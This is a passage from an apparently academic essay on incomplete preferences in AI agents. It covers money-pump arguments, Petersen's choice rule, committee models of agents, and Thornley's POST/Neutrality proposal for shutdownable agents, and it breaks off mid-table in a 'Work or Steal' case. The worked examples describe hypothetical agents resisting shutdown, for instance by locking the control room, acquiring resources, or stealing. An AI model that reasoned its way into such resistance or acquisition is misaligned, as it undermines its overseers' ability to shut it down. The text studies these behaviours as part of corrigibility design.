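Thornley mainly argues against a later version of Omohundro's exploitation argument. According to this version, "coherence theorems" show that an agent will follow dominated strategies unless it acts like an expected-utility maximiser. A strategy is dominated here if another strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and no worse in any other.

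Thornley argues that none of the theorems people cite shows that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and Savage's theorem both assume completeness as an axiom, and neither mentions dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments show that some agents will accept bets that guarantee a loss, but they constrain the agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem connects avoiding dominated policies with maximising expected utility, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

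Gustafsson's pumps are arguments with premises that one can deny, so Thornley does not count them as theorems. Gustafsson and Thornley also have different aims. Gustafsson wants to show that gaps are irrational, and he holds that one possible situation in which they force a loss is enough, however unlikely. Someone predicting a machine's behaviour needs a reason to think that training or self-modification would remove its gaps. The threat of being pumped is a weak reason if the machine can avoid it just as well by remembering past offers. But Thornley's argument removes only one reason to expect complete preferences, and a machine might end up with them for other reasons.

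### Petersen's rule

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) gives a formal choice rule that protects agents with gaps in their preferences, and proves what the rule guarantees. Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss. An opportunistic agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences permit it to, so the machine that trades away its wire does not meet this stricter standard.

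The rule builds on one that Richard Bradley proposed in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). Under Bradley's rule, Strong Maximality, an agent eliminates every option that is worse than another, and then any remaining option that it regards as exactly as good as an eliminated one. If its preferences are transitive, this gives the same result as maximality. Bradley requires only Suzumura consistency, which is weaker than transitivity and forbids cycles in which each option is at least as good as the next and at least one is strictly better.

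Petersen's version, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies to plans. At each point, the agent may follow any plan that Strong Maximality still allows and that was not strictly dominated earlier. The added condition only narrows the choice among acceptable plans, so it never makes the agent act against a preference. When the machine is at Tilt, keeping Tilt and moving to Stay are both acceptable. But at the start, the plan of trading twice was worse than keeping Acquire, so the machine keeps Tilt.

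The theorems cover agents that look ahead in different ways:

- A naive agent picks an acceptable plan at each step without asking whether it will later depart from it. If nothing is left to chance, Petersen proves that such an agent can reach every outcome that was acceptable at the start and no others. This also holds under uncertainty, provided that the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do after it.
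- A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices and reasons backwards from them. Strong Maximality alone does not make this agent opportunistic, because an option can pass every local comparison and still fail in the problem as a whole. Dynamic Strong Maximality does, even when the probability of an event depends on the agent's later plans.
- A resolute agent never carries out a plan that was worse than another at the start, so it needs no separate proof.

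In the case without chance, the result for naive agents holds because the agent loses options as it moves through the problem, and this can't make an acceptable plan unacceptable. Losing options can make a bad plan look acceptable, as Stay does once Acquire is gone, but the tie-breaking condition prevents this.

These theorems are consistent with Gustafsson's argument because Petersen's rule violates separability: it forbids Stay because of an option that is no longer available. But Gustafsson has to defend separability as a principle of rationality, since the theorems show that agents can violate it without losing anything by their own standards.

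### Trammelling

If a machine that has given up Acquire always keeps Tilt when offered Stay, it behaves as if it preferred Tilt to Stay. Petersen uses the term "trammelling" for the general worry that, over enough choices, trying to avoid dominated plans might make an agent act just like one with complete preferences.

This might happen if the machine knows it will receive ten offers, each of which gains it paperclips at the cost of staples. Its utilities add up, and it has no preference between accepting and refusing any single offer. We can rank the offers from best to worst, so that each gains fewer paperclips and costs more staples than the one above it. The machine could accept 1,024 different combinations. But if it accepts any three offers other than the top three, it does worse on both readings than if it had accepted the top three. The same is true of any other number, so only eleven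 plans are undominated, from accepting none to accepting all ten. Each is the plan that an agent with some fixed rate of exchange between paperclips and staples would choose. A machine that avoids dominated plans will therefore act as if it had such a rate, although it has none.

Petersen answers, in a part of the article written with Eric Chen, that we should distinguish what an agent may do from what it must do and what it actually does. All eleven plans are permissible and none is mandatory. The article compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the water, we can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't show that it preferred water. Any further choices the agent faces are part of the same problem, and its original plan should already have covered them.

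John Wentworth, who had argued together with David Lorell that incomplete preferences lead to dominated strategies, objects in a comment on the article that this changes the subject. On his reading, the agent picks a plan at the start and from then on acts as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan, so the trammelling still happens, but all at the first moment. He also thinks that the difference between mandatory and chosen actions is irrelevant to problems such as shutdown, where people care about what the machine does.

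Each is right about a different prediction. Wentworth's description is accurate for a single machine in a single run, and an engineer who has seen it accept four of the ten offers could estimate a rate of exchange. But if she reset the machine and repeated the offers, it might accept seven. If she started it at Tilt without ever offering it Acquire, it might also trade Tilt for Stay, which an agent that really preferred Tilt to Stay would refuse to do.

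Trammelling does not weaken the prediction that the machine will take resources that help on every reading. Suppose the dealer added an eleventh offer, which was free wire that was useful for both products and had no effect on the other offers. Every undominated plan would include accepting it.

Petersen's formal results about trammelling cover agents that have not thought of some of the choices they will face. If these choices bring no new outcomes, the agent remains as free as before to pick among its originally acceptable outcomes. If they do bring new outcomes, some trammelling can occur. A machine that traded Acquire for Tilt, and was then surprised by an offer of Stay, would have to keep Tilt despite the gap. But an agent may still choose freely between options that are unranked against each other, as long as none of them is worse than any other outcome in the problem. This result assumes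 transitive preferences and no chance events.

Petersen also puts a limit on trammelling when the outcomes can be sorted into classes so that the agent ranks or judges equal every pair within a class and compares no pair across classes. The agent's choice is then guaranteed to stay arbitrary among at least as many outcomes as there are classes. This limit would apply to an agent whose only gaps are between lives of different lengths. It doesn't apply to the machine once Middle (15, 8) is available. The machine ranks Stay against both Middle and Acquire but does not rank Middle against Acquire, so its outcomes can't be sorted this way. The limit also doesn't apply to any other agent that has an option it ranks below two others that it doesn't rank against each other.

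### A larger menu that is worse on every reading

An agent that avoids money pumps can keep the resources it has. Whether it wants more of them depends on what it expects to do with them. Tarsney's result that a larger menu is never worse assumes that the agent will later pick the best option by the utility function in question. An agent with several admissible utility functions may not do this.

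The following example is our own. Suppose the machine's present plant is worth (10, 10). It can keep the plant or sell it for enough money to build one of three others: a specialised paperclip plant worth (16, 1), a specialised staple plant worth (1, 16), or a modern mixed plant worth (11, 11). Money is the standard example of a resource that serves almost any goal. A pure paperclip maker and a pure staple maker would both sell, since each could then get 16 instead of 10.

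The machine does not rank the three new plants against one another, so maximality permits it to build any of them. If it will pick at random, selling has an expected utility on each reading of

(16 + 1 + 11)/3 = 28/3 ≈ 9.3.

This is less than 10, so selling is worse on both readings. If the money could also rebuild the old plant, the machine's menu would include everything it started with, but would still be worth only about 9.3. The machine would never choose the old plant, because the mixed plant is better on both readings.

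| How the machine will choose after selling | Expected utility of selling | Compared with keeping the plant (10, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| At random among all three plants | (9.3, 9.3) | Worse on both readings |
| At random between the specialised plants | (8.5, 8.5) | Worse on both readings |
| Always the paperclip plant | (16, 1) | Unranked |
| Always the mixed plant | (11, 11) | Better on both readings |

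If the machine can commit itself to the mixed plant before it sells, selling is a gain on every reading. The commitment does not have to be certain to hold. If the machine will build the mixed plant with probability *q* and is otherwise equally likely to build either specialised plant, selling is worth 8.5 + 2.5*q* on each reading, which is more than 10 when *q* is above 60%.

The argument that agents will acquire resources because resources give them more options therefore needs an assumption about how they will later choose. Agents with complete preferences meet it automatically, and agents with incomplete preferences can meet it by planning. If the machine compares whole plans, "sell and build the mixed plant" is better than "keep the present plant" on both readings, so Petersen's rule rules out keeping the present plant. Gustafsson's precautionary rule gives the same result even if the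 machine does not commit to a plan, because none of the new plants is worse than the present one and the mixed plant is better. That rule depends on which outcomes are possible, not on how probable they are, so the machine would sell even if it knew that it would then pick a new plant at random.

Planning makes the sale predictable, but it does not guarantee that the machine will benefit on both readings. Petersen's rule also permits plans to sell and then build either specialised plant. If the machine picks one of the three permitted plans at random, its expected utility is again about 9.3. None of these plans is worse than another available plan, but picking among them at random is worse on both readings than keeping the plant. To be sure of benefiting on both readings, the machine has to settle on the mixed plant or something close to it.

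This is harder for a machine whose goal is indeterminate between pure paperclips and pure staples. The mixed plant is best on neither reading, so E-admissibility does not permit it. In Williams's solution to Elga's case, each reading came with its own plan, and the machine took the step the plans shared. Here, both plans begin by selling. But if the machine then chooses at random which plan to finish, selling is worth only 8.5 on each reading. The solution worked for Elga's case because the machine would have made a random choice with or without waiting, whereas here it can avoid that choice by keeping its plant.

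A larger menu can still be better for an agent that chooses at random. In the earlier example with three crates, a machine that aimed for paperclips or staples at random would have a 37.5% chance of each product in its present plant and a 45% chance in the larger one, because the extra wire and electricity make it better at everything it might aim for. Selling the plant is different because it gives the machine new ways to specialise, which are a disadvantage to an agent that can't be sure which one it will take.

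Such an agent has a reason to acquire a way to bind its own later choices, which neither a pure paperclip maker nor a pure staple maker needs in this case. The machine keeps its plant and gets (10, 10) if it can't commit itself, but it can sell and get (11, 11) if it can. It would therefore give up almost 1 on each reading for the ability to commit.

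## Agents modelled as committees that must agree

An agent that can't bind its own later choices is much like a group whose members don't trust one another. In 2019, Wentworth proposed modelling agents with incomplete preferences as such groups. In his model, the agent is a committee whose members each have a single utility function, and it leaves its current position only if the change would make no member worse off.

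### One veto for each reading

The wire-bending machine's committee has a paperclip member and a staple member. If the machine is at Stay (10, 6), the committee accepts an offer of Acquire (14, 9) because both members gain. The staple member would lose 2 under Tilt (20, 4), so it vetoes that offer. The committee behaves much like a machine that follows Bewley's inertia rule and takes every gain the rule allows, except that it also accepts changes that help one member without hurting the other, such as the supplier's free paperclip tool.

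Wentworth's example is a diner who always accepts a pizza with both mushrooms and pepperoni, but won't trade a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one or the reverse. A committee of a mushroom lover and a pepperoni lover would make the same choices, so the diner need not have a hidden ranking of the two toppings. Like a machine that follows inertia, the committee would also be safe from money pumps.

If there are finitely many outcomes and chance plays no role, a committee like this can represent any preferences without cycles, though it may need more than two members. Wentworth left the extension to lotteries open. The theorem of Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok supplies much of that extension, since each utility function in their representation can serve as a committee member.

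### The order of offers

A committee's final position can depend on the order of the offers. The committee would accept a move from Stay to either Acquire (14, 9) or Middle (15, 8). But if Acquire is offered first, the staple member will then veto Middle, and if Middle is offered first, the paperclip member will then veto Acquire.

The order of offers can also determine how much the machine ends up owning. Suppose a small supply contract would put it at (12, 12) and a large one at (30, 11). If the large contract comes first, the machine accepts it and keeps it. If the small one comes first, the staple member later vetoes the large one because it would lose one unit. An observer who knows both utility functions and every offer can predict that the machine will leave Stay, but needs to know the order to predict how much it will acquire.

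Wentworth traces this path dependence to internal states that an observer may not see. The machine has the same extra wire at Acquire and Middle, but it accepts an offer of (14.5, 9.5) at Acquire and rejects it at Middle, where the paperclip member already has 15. An engineer who only counted coils would see two apparently identical machines respond differently to the same offer. Wentworth's main example is a financial market in which traders accept only trades that don't make them worse off. The market's response to an outside offer depends on how wealth is distributed among the traders, so he argued that no single utility function describes the market, even though nobody can exploit it.

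### Contracts between members

In 2023, Wentworth changed his mind. He and Lorell argued that the members of such a committee would gain by signing contracts in advance, and that these contracts would make the committee's preferences complete.

To see how a contract helps, suppose the machine has another option, Reverse (7, 16), which converts paperclip presses into staple presses. From Stay, the staple member vetoes Tilt and the paperclip member vetoes Reverse. But a fair coin toss between the two is worth

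0.5 × (20, 4) + 0.5 × (7, 16) = (13.5, 10),

which is better than (10, 6) for both members. If they can agree to toss the coin and accept the result, the proposal passes. The coin doesn't have to be fair. If it selects Tilt with probability *p*, the two expected utilities are 7 + 13*p* and 16 − 12*p*, so both members gain as long as *p* is between about 23% and 83%. These limits don't depend on the units of either scale.

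Tilt and Reverse could also be trades for resources, with the same numbers. In Tilt, the machine could give up staples for a stock of wire that fits only the paperclip presses. Reverse could be the opposite trade, in which it gives up paperclips for wire that fits only the staple presses. A committee that votes on each offer separately refuses both, while one that can bargain will agree to one of them. The bargaining committee therefore accepts a wider range of resource gains.

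Bargaining can also lead the committee away from general-purpose resources. If the coin selects Tilt with probability 56%, the toss is worth (14.28, 9.28), which is better than Acquire (14, 9) on both readings. If the options exclude one another, the members will therefore choose a gamble on a specialised plant over wire that both could use. If Tilt and Reverse are press conversions, the machine ends up with no extra wire.

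Wentworth and Lorell's argument is about chains of trades. Suppose the machine can reach Acquire from Stay only through Tilt. Both members prefer Acquire to Stay, but the staple member vetoes the move from Stay to Tilt, and the paperclip member vetoes the move from Tilt to Acquire. Each could agree to give up its veto on that move if the other does the same.

Whether this exchange is fair depends on how often each offer will come up. Suppose the machine is equally likely to start at Stay or Tilt and will receive one offer to move to the next position in the chain. Without a contract, it never moves, which is worth (15, 5) on average. If both members give up their vetoes, it ends at Tilt or Acquire with equal probability, which is worth (17, 6.5) on average. The chance of ending at Tilt is still one half, but the other half now goes to Acquire instead of Stay.

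Now suppose the machine starts at Tilt three quarters of the time. If both members always gave up their vetoes, the paperclip member's average would fall from 17.5 to 15.5, so it would not sign the contract. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising the contract. If the paperclip member gives up its veto with probability 1/3 and the staple member always gives up its own, the chance of ending at Tilt stays at three quarters. The paperclip member's average rises from 17.5 to 18.5, and the staple member's rises from 4.5 to 5.25.

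They argue that such a contract is available whenever an agent prefers one option to another and has no preference between either of them and a third, as in the ice-cream example. Without that pattern, a single utility function can represent the agent's preferences by treating unranked options as ties. A committee that keeps signing beneficial contracts should therefore end up with no preferential gaps.

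The coin toss shows what the completed preferences might look like. Consider the sum

12 × paperclip utility + 13 × staple utility.

The sum is 292 for both Tilt and Reverse, 285 for Acquire, 284 for Middle and 198 for Stay. The contract to toss the coin sets a rate at which the machine trades one committee member's interests against another's. The committee then acts like a single agent that maximises the sum and uses the coin to break the tie between Tilt and Reverse.

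### What the contracts require

The members must be able to commit to the result of the coin toss. If the coin selects Tilt, the staple member faces a drop from 6 to 4 and would want to veto the change. This is a risk mainly between the toss and the conversion of the presses, because once the machine is at Tilt, the paperclip member's veto prevents it from going back.

It is unclear why an agent would keep a bargain between its own parts. *Coalitional agency*, an openly speculative essay on agents whose goals bargain with one another, says that an agent may come under great pressure to break commitments that an earlier, less informed version of itself made. The essay tentatively answers that an agent that breaks its past self's commitments has no reason to expect its future self to keep its current ones. It adds that old commitments are often easy to honour for an agent that has become smarter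 and richer. If so, acquiring resources could make later bargains easier to keep.

The members also need similar beliefs about the odds. The paperclip member will accept the coin toss only if it puts the chance of Tilt above 23%, and the staple member only if it puts that chance below 83%. If each is pessimistic enough about its own chances, they will refuse a toss that would benefit both. They will agree more readily when both are optimistic, though at least one of them is then wrong about the odds.

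Randomising works only if the members judge lotteries by their expected utility. A machine that follows Lederman's Negative Dominance could refuse the toss, because it prefers neither Tilt nor Reverse to Stay. Side payments can replace the coin if one member has something to give the other. Suppose the machine can sell paperclips and buy staples, giving up 3 units of paperclip utility for each unit of staple utility it gains. After moving to Tilt, it could trade 9 units of paperclip utility for 3 of staple utility and reach (11, 7), which is better than Stay for both members. The trade requires a market price for the products, but the machine doesn't need a rate of exchange between its values.

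The offers covered by the contract must also have some chance of arising. If nobody will ever offer to move the machine from Tilt to Acquire, the paperclip member gives up nothing by waiving its veto over that move, and the staple member gets nothing in return.

### Planning without contracts

Wentworth and Lorell also assume that each member votes on one offer at a time without considering later offers. Thornley objects that this short-sighted veto is only one of the rules an agent with incomplete preferences might use. An agent could instead compare whole sequences of trades, as it would under Petersen's rule. If the machine knows it can go from Stay to Tilt and then to Acquire, it will not remain at Stay. It gets the gain that the contract was supposed to provide, while its preferences remain incomplete.

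Wentworth replied that looking ahead is not enough, because the agent would also have to know which trades it will be offered. He thinks small decision trees, in which the agent knows every branch, are a poor model of real environments. Thornley answers that the agent can apply the same rule to lotteries. Suppose the machine is at Stay and someone offers it Tilt, with a chance *c* that an offer of Acquire will follow. The plan of accepting Tilt, and then Acquire if it is offered, is worth 20 − 6*c* on the paperclip reading and 4 + 5*c* on the staple reading. If *c* is above 40%, this plan is better than Stay on both readings, so the machine should move to Tilt. If *c* is lower, the machine has no preference between the plan and Stay, and neither choice is a mistake by its own standards.

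Thornley also argues that a short-sighted agent has no incentive to change, because it never notices what it is missing. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a designer, evolution or a training process might instead shape the preferences of such an agent. Thornley accepts that this could produce complete preferences, but points out that designers could also aim to keep the preferences incomplete.

He adds that closing a gap helps a short-sighted agent only if some sequences of offers are more likely than others. Suppose the machine must pick Stay or Tilt. In half of cases, picking Tilt leads to an offer of Acquire, and in the other half, picking Stay leads to an offer of an improved Tilt. If the machine picks Stay with probability *p*, the chance that it ends up with something worse than it could have had is

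0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5,

whichever preference the designer gives it.

Agents may close the gaps in their preferences even if they don't need to. Thornley himself says an agent may have no objection to turning a gap into a preference, because the new preference won't make it choose anything it now disprefers, and he calls this a serious limitation. The two sides largely agree about resource acquisition, since a machine that makes contracts and a machine that plans will both accept gains that a committee voting on one offer at a time would refuse.

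### Dividing a gain

So far the members have disagreed about which changes are good, but they can also block each other over who gets to use a resource they both consider good. Suppose a supplier offers the machine twelve loads of wire, and each load adds 1 to the utility of whichever product it goes to. If the paperclip presses get *x* loads, the result is (10 + *x*, 18 − *x*). Any split that gives some wire to each product is better than Stay for both members.

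A short-sighted committee accepts the first such split proposed, even one as uneven as (21, 7). It then rejects all other splits, because each would take wire from one member. Members who look ahead may do worse. The staple member might veto (21, 7) in the hope of getting (12, 16), and the paperclip member might do the reverse. If the supplier leaves before they agree, the machine remains at Stay, even though both splits were better than Stay on every reading.

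The Nash bargaining solution, a standard proposal in economics, picks the result that maximises the product of the members' gains. Here the gains multiply to *x*(12 − *x*), which is highest when each product gets six loads, giving (16, 12). Rescaling one member's utility multiplies every such product of gains by the same number, so the solution doesn't require a common scale. In the coin-toss example, it selects Tilt with a probability of about 53%.

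If the machine maximised a weighted sum of the two utilities, trading them off at a fixed rate, it would give all twelve loads to the product with the larger weight. With equal weights, it would be indifferent between all the splits, and even the smallest incentive could tip it towards either extreme. A fair coin toss for all twelve loads would be worth (16, 12) to the members, the same as an even split, because each member's utility is linear in wire. But the loser of the toss would have a strong reason to go back on the deal, whereas both members gain under an even split. Members who don't trust each other to keep a deal might do better to agree on a procedure, such as letting one member divide the wire and the other choose a share.

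Bargaining is also harder if the members can hide facts about themselves. The staple member could claim that it needs at least ten loads to benefit at all. A theorem by the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite shows that such private information can prevent a buyer and a seller from making some trades that would benefit both, whatever procedure they use, unless someone subsidises them.

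The members could take delivery first and settle the division later. This is safe for a member if the worst outcome is getting none of the new wire. It is riskier if the resource would let the winner of a later dispute take over the whole plant. Suppose the result would be (28, 1) if the paperclip member won and (3, 24) if the staple member won. The staple member would accept delivery only if it thought its chance of winning was above about 22%, and the paperclip member only if it thought its own chance was above 28%. A member that thinks its chance is too low will therefore veto a resource that would be very useful under its control.

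### Real members or a way to represent gaps

The committee's members can hold out, hide information or fight over the wire only if they are real parts of the machine. Wentworth's representation result doesn't require them to be. It shows that the machine chooses as a committee would, just as a single utility function can describe an agent that has no such function stored inside it.

In a discussion of the theorems on avoiding money pumps, Petersen distinguished a group agent from a single agent with incomplete preferences. Wentworth replied that if the group's members would trade with one another, the single agent should commit in advance to acting the same way. Wentworth's reply seems right for the coin toss. A machine that compares whole lotteries by their expected utility on each reading already prefers the toss to Stay, whether or not it has members who could make an agreement. But the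 reply seems wrong for the twelve loads of wire. When any of several splits would be better than Stay on every reading, a single agent has no reason to remain at Stay, because it has no members holding out for different splits and can pick one at random.

If the machine's goal is indeterminate, the committee members are even less like real parts of it. "It wants paperclips" and "it wants staples" are then two acceptable interpretations of the whole machine, so no bargaining can take place between them.

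An agent's behaviour may also fit many different sets of members. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) represent an agent as a probability distribution over a fixed list of outcomes, such as the next words a language model might produce. They prove that any such agent can be split into any number of distinct members whose combined distribution is the original one. The distribution alone is therefore not enough to determine which members, if any, the agent really has.

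In this model, a member's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. The combined probability of an outcome is the product of the members' probabilities, each raised to the power of that member's weight, rescaled so that the probabilities of all outcomes add up to 1. A member benefits from joining if its expected utility is higher under the combined distribution than under its own.

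For example, suppose two equally weighted members each assign 90% probability to the same favourite outcome. One gives the remaining two outcomes 8% and 2%, and the other gives them 2% and 8%. The combined distribution is about 91.8%, 4.1% and 4.1%, and both members benefit slightly because it puts more weight on their shared favourite. A simple average of the two distributions, 90%, 5% and 5%, would leave both worse off.

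Lee and colleagues prove that simple averaging can never benefit some members without harming others, compared with choosing one member at random to act as dictator. This doesn't conflict with the coin toss between Tilt and Reverse, which benefits both members, because the toss is compared with Stay. Each member would do better still if it ran the plant alone, since the paperclip member would then get 20 and the staple member 16.

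Because the list of outcomes is fixed, the model doesn't cover the acquisition of resources. But one of its results suggests a problem with using a committee to predict which gains an agent will accept. A combination that benefits an agent can harm one of that agent's members. Suppose the paperclip member were split into a steel-paperclip member and a brass-paperclip member, each with a veto. The committee might then reject a stock of steel wire that it accepted when the paperclip member had a single vote. An observer who divides an agent too finely will predict fewer acquisitions than the agent would make.

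Experiments could provide some evidence that the committee members are real. An engineer could have the supplier make the machine a take-it-or-leave-it offer of the twelve loads of wire, with six assigned to each product. She could then reset the machine and have the supplier offer the same wire with the split left open. A machine that merely has incomplete preferences should accept both offers. If the machine reliably accepts the fixed split but lets the open offer expire, this suggests that parts of it are bargaining with one another, and that she will have to learn how they bargain to predict which resources it will acquire.

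## Whether neutrality about shutdown also stops resource acquisition

So far, the wire-bending machine's preferences have had gaps because it values two products. Designers could also create such gaps on purpose. Thornley proposes training agents to have no preference about when people shut them down, so that they have no motive to resist. Although survival and resources usually appear together on lists of convergent means, this gap doesn't stop an agent from gathering resources, and it can even remove a reason for restraint.

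### From gaps to neutrality

A trajectory is one possible life of an agent, and its length is the number of timesteps before shutdown. An agent satisfies Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST) if it has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths. Such an agent never prefers a long trajectory to a short one, however much the long one is improved. If its ranking were complete, its lack of preference would be indifference, and adding one paperclip to the long trajectory would give it a reason to resist shutdown. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) train for POST by giving agents less reward when they keep choosing the same trajectory length.

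A capable agent chooses between lotteries, because it can't be sure how long it will run. Thornley calls two lotteries same-length if they give some probability to exactly the same run lengths, however different those probabilities are. Two options are still same-length lotteries if allowing shutdown brings a 99% chance of shutdown at the next timestep and resisting brings only a 1% chance. He argues that a competent agent's options will always be same-length lotteries. If an action made the agent certain that it would not run for some length of time, no later evidence could change its mind, and it might bet everything against that length for no gain.

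Thornley then extends POST to lotteries, so that the agent has preferences only between same-length lotteries. If two lotteries have no length in common, this follows from Negative Dominance, since the agent prefers no possible result of one to any possible result of the other. It is harder to show for lotteries that share only some lengths. For example, $3 for certain in a one-step life looks better than a lottery with a 2/3 chance of $2 in a one-step life and a 1/3 chance of $5 in a two-step life, because the $3 beats the $2 and is unranked against the $5. But Thornley constructs six lotteries that, like Francis and Gustafsson's three, would give the agent circular preferences if it had the apparent preference in every such pair. He thinks having it in some pairs but not others would be arbitrary, so the agent must have it in none.

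The next step is a principle called If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts (ILPACS). Suppose an ice-cream shop spins a wheel to decide which flavour you get for free. You have no preference between any of the flavours, and the server offers to bias the wheel towards one of them for a dollar. Thornley claims you would refuse, whether your lack of preference is indifference or a gap. More exactly, suppose lottery X can lead to X₁, …, Xₙ and lottery Y can lead to Y₁, …, Yₙ, each with a probability strictly between 0 and 1. If the agent has no preference among the Xs, finds each Xᵢ at least as good as Yᵢ, and prefers at least one Xᵢ to the corresponding Yᵢ, then it prefers X to Y whatever the probabilities are.

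One of his reasons is that if you let the wheel choose the flavour on Monday, when you could have picked one yourself, it would be strange to pay to bias the wheel on Tuesday, when you can't pick. He also expects training to teach the principle. A robot that bribes a barista for the right-hand one of two identical coffees wastes its user's money, so its trainers will correct it.

We can now divide any lottery X by length, where Xᵢ is what X gives the agent if its life lasts *i* timesteps. Because these parts differ in length, POST ensures that the agent has no preference among them, so ILPACS applies. It follows that if X and Y are same-length lotteries, and X is at least as good as Y at every length and better at some, the agent will always choose X. Thornley calls this Neutrality. Roughly, the agent never gives anything up to change how likely it is to live for one length of time rather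 than another.

### Allow and Resist

Suppose an agent cares only about paperclips and knows that people want to shut it down. If it doesn't resist, it makes one paperclip in the first timestep and has a 10% chance of reaching a second timestep, in which it would make two more. If it resists, it makes no paperclips in the first timestep but has a 90% chance of reaching the second.

| Length of life | Allow | Resist |
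|---|---|---|
| One timestep | 1 paperclip (90% chance) | 0 paperclips (10% chance) |
| Two timesteps | 3 paperclips (10% chance) | 2 paperclips (90% chance) |
| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised expected paperclips would resist shutdown, but a neutral agent allows it because Allow gives one more paperclip than Resist at either length.

To generalise this, Thornley adds a premise called Resisting Shutdown is Costly, or ReSIC. It holds in a situation if, for every available way of resisting shutdown, there is a way of allowing it that is at least as good at every length and better at some. Neutrality then makes the agent prefer that alternative, and maximality rules out choosing an option when the agent prefers another. The agent therefore never resists where ReSIC is true. He thinks ReSIC is true in almost all situations, because resisting uses time, energy or computing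 power that the agent could have put directly towards what it values. For the same reason, a neutral agent won't usually go out of its way to get itself shut down.

Agreement among admissible utility functions is not enough to establish this result. Suppose each function counts paperclips and adds a bonus of *K* for a two-step life, where *K* can be any positive or negative number. Together these functions represent the gap between the two lengths. Allow is then worth 1.2 + 0.1*K* and Resist 1.8 + 0.9*K*, so Resist is better when *K* is above −0.75 and worse when it is below. An agent that relied on unanimity alone would therefore have no preference between them, and maximality would permit it to resist. ILPACS supplies the preference that keeps it from resisting, so anyone who rejects ILPACS for agents with gaps can also reject the conclusion.

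### What resources add within a life

Suppose the wire-bending machine satisfies POST, cares only about paperclips and makes ten of them per timestep. It could lock the control room that contains its shutdown button, which would take a little production time. It could also get more wire, which would let it make twelve paperclips per timestep.

| Length of life | Carry on | Lock the control room | Obtain more wire |
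|---|---|---|---|
| One timestep | 10 | 9 | 12 |
| Two timesteps | 20 | 19 | 24 |

The lock makes a long life more likely but doesn't improve a life of any given length, so a neutral machine won't install it. The wire improves a life of either length, so the machine will always choose it over carrying on. If the wire doesn't affect when shutdown comes, taking it is also a unanimous gain, because the bonus *K* then adds the same amount to both options.

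A neutral agent therefore has no reason to acquire locks, guards or decoys whose only use is to postpone shutdown, but it still has the usual reasons to acquire wire, money and computing power. Better technology and greater intelligence, which Bostrom also lists as convergent values, would likewise help it within a life of fixed length.

### Exploit and Invest

Most resources take time to yield a benefit. In a case that Thornley calls Exploit or Invest, an agent works to increase its user's bank balance. It can choose Exploit, which earns $1 in the first timestep and nothing in the second, or Invest, which earns nothing in the first and $3 in the second. Either way, the agent has a 1% chance of being shut down before the second timestep.

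| Length of life | Exploit | Invest |
|---|---|---|
| One timestep | $1 | $0 |
| Two timesteps | $1 | $3 |
| Sum over lengths | 2 | 3 |

Exploit is better if the agent's life is short and Invest is better if it is long, so Neutrality does not settle the choice. An agent that couldn't invest would be of little use, so Thornley derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+. Under this condition, the agent has a separate utility function for each length of life. It evaluates an option by adding up the option's expected utility at each length, ignoring how likely each length is. Invest totals 3 and Exploit totals 2, so the agent chooses Invest.

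Adding these numbers requires a common scale, which the machine's paperclip and staple readings lacked. Designers can create one by training the agent to be indifferent between certain lotteries, a method inspired by the philosopher Frank Ramsey. One lottery is an even chance of a one-step life that earns $1 or a two-step life that earns nothing. The other has the same odds, but the two-step life earns the $1 and the one-step life earns nothing. If the agent is indifferent between them, an extra dollar is worth the same at both lengths. The trainers also have to rule out another gap by checking that any improvement to either lottery makes the agent choose it.

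We can use this scale to see why Neutrality+ favours Invest. Suppose a lottery gives an even chance of a one-step life worth 0 or a two-step life worth 2.8. Invest is as good as this lottery at the first length and better at the second, so a neutral agent prefers Invest. Because both lengths share the scale, the agent is indifferent if we move 1.2 units from the long life to the short one. The new lottery gives 1.2 at the first length and 1.6 at the second, which is better than Exploit at both. By transitivity, the agent prefers Invest to Exploit. With more than two lengths, Thornley's proof also uses a weak form of independence.

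He points out that Neutrality+ makes the agent's preferences complete over same-length lotteries. If competent agents only ever choose between such lotteries, the gaps in the agent's preferences no longer show up in its choices once it is deployed. It then acts like an expected-utility maximiser that is certain it can't affect when shutdown comes, so the usual arguments for resource acquisition, which assume a complete ranking, apply to it again.

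### Investments that shutdown will probably cut short

The sums for Exploit and Invest do not depend on the 1% chance of early shutdown. If the chance were 99%, Exploit would still earn $1 on average, while Invest would earn only 3 cents. An agent that maximised expected earnings would then exploit, but an agent that satisfies Neutrality+ would still invest, because the sum for Invest is 3 and the sum for Exploit is 2.

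The difference can be large for slow investments. Suppose an agent may live for one to ten timesteps, and a dollar is worth the same at every length. It can spend $1 now on equipment that returns *R* dollars in the tenth timestep. The purchase loses $1 at each of the nine shorter lengths and gains *R* − 1 dollars at the longest, so the agent will buy the equipment if *R* is more than 10. An expected-utility maximiser with only a 1% chance of reaching the tenth timestep would require a return of more than $100.

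Designers can reduce this effect by adjusting the scales. Thornley explains that if they want an agent to act as though one length were half as likely as another, they can train it to treat an extra dollar at the first length like an extra 50 cents at the second. If money in a one-step life counted more than twice as much as money in a two-step life, the agent would choose Exploit. He criticizes earlier shutdown proposals by Armstrong and Holtman because their agents would make long-term investments even when shutdown was very likely to come first.

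But training fixes these scales in advance, so they do not change when the probabilities of shutdown do. Suppose an engineer announces that she will shut the machine down tonight. An ordinary maximiser would cancel its orders for new equipment because it would not be around to use it. The neutral machine would keep buying equipment, although it would also let her shut it down.

### When shutdown no longer deters

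In Thornley's case Work or Steal, the agent again wants to increase its user's bank balance. Working earns $1 in the first timestep and stealing earns $2. Stealing makes people much more likely to shut the agent down before the second timestep, in which it would earn $100.

| | Work | Steal |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of shutdown after one timestep | 1% | 99% |
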